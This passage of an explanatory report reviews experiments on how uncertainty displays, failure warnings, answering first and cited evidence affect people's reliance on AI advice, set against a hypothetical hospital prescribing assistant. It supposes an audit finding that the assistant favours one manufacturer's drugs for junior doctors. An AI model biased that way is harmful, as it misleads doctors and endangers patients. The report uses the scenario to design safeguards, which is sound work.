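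When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this from data they had already collected and did not test it on new people. They also measured what people believed, and more accurate beliefs may not be enough to improve decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A doctor who learns that a model's suggestion is doubtful still needs a better way to choose the treatment.

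The wording of uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than a less personal phrase did. In the paper's own experiment, 192 people without medical jobs received eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step in a diagram of the argument, and some saw the uncertain words marked in red.

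| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| A score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Uncertain words marked | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more often overall, with no sign that it made them more selective. People who saw a score for each step clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty information, so the display partly replaced independent checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have failed because models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

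### Describing where the model fails

A warning about a model's known weakness can help even when the model's confidence is misleading. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested short warnings like this on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. They used a mock AI to control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. In the review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

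A third of the participants worked without the AI. The others saw its answers, and half of these also saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" on cases from the weak groups. In the review task, which had only two possible answers, someone who saw these lines could have got 26 of 30 cases right (19 + 3 + 4) by accepting the AI's answer on ordinary cases and reversing it on weak ones, compared with 22 for the AI alone.

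People didn't come close to this. In the review task, those who saw the warnings did better than people without the AI but worse than the AI itself. In the bird task, they did better than both. With satellite images, the groups did not differ significantly. People who saw the warnings were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

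The warnings did more to reduce underreliance than overreliance. In all three tasks, people who saw warnings on the weak cases relied more on the AI for the other cases, where it was right 95 per cent of the time. On the weak cases, the effect varied from no improvement to a clear improvement on two similar kinds of woodpecker.

Cabrera and colleagues themselves chose the groups of cases where the AI was weak. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) instead proposes learning rules about when to rely on the AI from data, and teaching them to people before they start using it. For the hospital, training might include past prescriptions for newly licensed drugs, so that doctors see the interaction checker fail before they use it in treating patients.

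### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's will notice when the two differ and have to choose between them. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. These methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites this research for the finding that people less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to overrely.

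Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a different way to make people think. They asked 400 people to answer two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and to count the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice, some saw it with a reminder to verify it, and some saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The rest saw advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

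The table shows the results for the reasoning questions, leaving out cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice.

| Type of advice | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting words or only implying the answer made people resist wrong advice more often, but both also seem to have made them follow correct advice less often. The trade-off was clearer in the jar task. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, implying the answer raised resistance to bad advice from 15 to 43 per cent but lowered the use of good advice from 91 to 67 per cent. People also took significantly longer when the answer was only implied.

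The reminder did best on the reasoning questions, even though it was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. But its effect on the balance between relying on right and wrong advice was only just significant, and the effect did not appear in the jar task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent message. Everyone in their experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helps by itself.

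### Choosing when the AI takes part

People can also decide, before they know an AI's answer, whether to let it act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of question, a moderator read out clues, and any player or AI teammate could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game.

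The researchers estimated how each team would have scored without muting the AI. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and they achieved 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how the AI would perform. But their timing was poor. In 73 per cent of cases they muted the AI too late, after it might already have lost them points. In 18 per cent they muted it an average of about ten questions too early and lost its help.

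In the other type of question, teams gave their own answer first and then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of cases where they could have done so, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent. Their accuracy rose from 42.8 to 81.7 per cent after they saw the AI answers. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Committing to an answer first may therefore make people too ready to accept anything that confirms it.

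Teams switched away from wrong answers 12 per cent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. This finding applies to answers teams had already seen, not to the decision to mute an AI. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the better AI agents may have cited more clues. Teams also favoured explanations with quotations, although quotations were not among the best signs of a correct answer.

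In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested evidence in a more controlled way. They had an AI check facts in sentences written by the Gemini language model, kept its verdict when it was confident, and gave the other sentences to people. Separate groups each received one of nine kinds of help from the AI, and another group received none.

On the low-confidence sentences, search results with selected quotations from web pages gave the best balance. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people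 without help when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance.

When the researchers repeated part of the experiment after participants had gained practice, people had become much more accurate without help. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made them perform worse. Evidence also has to be relevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support.

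### Telling doctors what an audit found

Suppose auditors find that the hospital's assistant favours one manufacturer's drugs when the user is a junior doctor, and the hospital decides to keep using its treatment suggestions. A confidence score can't convey this finding, because the score may be just as high when the suggestion is biased. A general reminder to verify the advice doesn't tell the doctor what to look for.

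A description of a model's failure could help people rely on it selectively. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that these descriptions tell people whether to rely on an answer and what to do if they shouldn't, stay short, and cover only common or serious problems. Suppose an audit found that an AI assistant was biased towards one drug manufacturer. When the assistant recommends one of that company's drugs to a junior doctor, the screen could mention the audit's finding and list equivalent drugs. Senior doctors wouldn't need to see this note, and neither would a junior doctor who was reading a summary.

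To support the note, the hospital could ask junior doctors to name a drug before seeing the suggestion, then count how often they switched to the manufacturer's product to check whether the bias was still affecting prescriptions. It could also switch off the suggestions for junior doctors only. This would work even if nobody read the note, but those doctors would lose the good suggestions too.

None of the experiments above gave users a finding from a real audit. Cabrera and colleagues came closest, but their warnings stated how often the AI failed on each kind of case. An auditor may know only that the assistant favours a manufacturer, and many of its recommendations for that company's drugs may still be right. The hospital could test its note by giving it to half the junior doctors and comparing how often each group followed biased and unbiased suggestions. Asking doctors whether they understood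 the note would not be enough, since people in the drone experiment knew which drone was faulty and still performed only slightly better.

Warnings on some suggestions also affect how doctors treat the others. Suppose 60 of 100 suggestions are right, and the hospital puts warnings on 30, of which 24 are wrong. Of the other 70, 54 are right, so they deserve more trust than before (77 per cent are right, up from 60). But a doctor who takes the absence of a warning as approval will still accept 16 wrong ones.

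A clean audit is harder to communicate because it can't be attached to a particular suggestion. If the hospital put an "audited" label on every screen, doctors might read it as a guarantee of accuracy, even if the auditors had looked only for bias towards a manufacturer. It would be safer to say on the page about the assistant's limits that the auditors looked for this bias and found none.

### What happens when errors become rare?

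Half of the answers in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were about a quarter of those from Cabrera and colleagues' mock AI, so these results may not apply to an assistant that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

The value of a warning depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a warning appears on 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Warnings on wrong answers | Warnings on right answers | Share of warnings on wrong answers |
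|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

With 200 errors, a doctor has good reason to reject an answer that carries a warning. With only ten errors, rejecting every such answer would discard 99 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones, so she should check them instead. If nearly every check finds nothing wrong, she may stop checking. The hospital could show fewer warnings by raising the threshold, but it would miss more of the errors.

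Making doctors decide before they see the model's answer also takes more time per error caught as errors become rarer. If it adds a minute per answer and catches half the errors, the hospital spends 10 minutes for each error it catches when 20 per cent of answers are wrong, and 200 minutes when 1 per cent are. Spending 200 minutes may still be worthwhile for a drug that could kill a patient, but probably not for a routine summary.

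Doctors also get fewer chances to learn where a model fails when the model is better. In the quiz tournaments, teams quickly found out whether an AI was right, and over the course of play they became much better at choosing the correct AI teammate when their two disagreed. A doctor who sees 20 suggestions a day from a model that is 99 per cent accurate will see about one error a week, and may never find out that it was wrong. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users a running record of where an AI has succeeded and failed. The hospital could build this record from all its doctors' cases, so that each doctor could learn from errors in her colleagues' cases too.

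The record would need to start over after each major update. If the supplier fixed the interaction checker's weakness on newly licensed drugs, the old warning would lead doctors to reject good answers. If the update introduced a new weakness, doctors would have no warning until someone at the hospital noticed the first failures.
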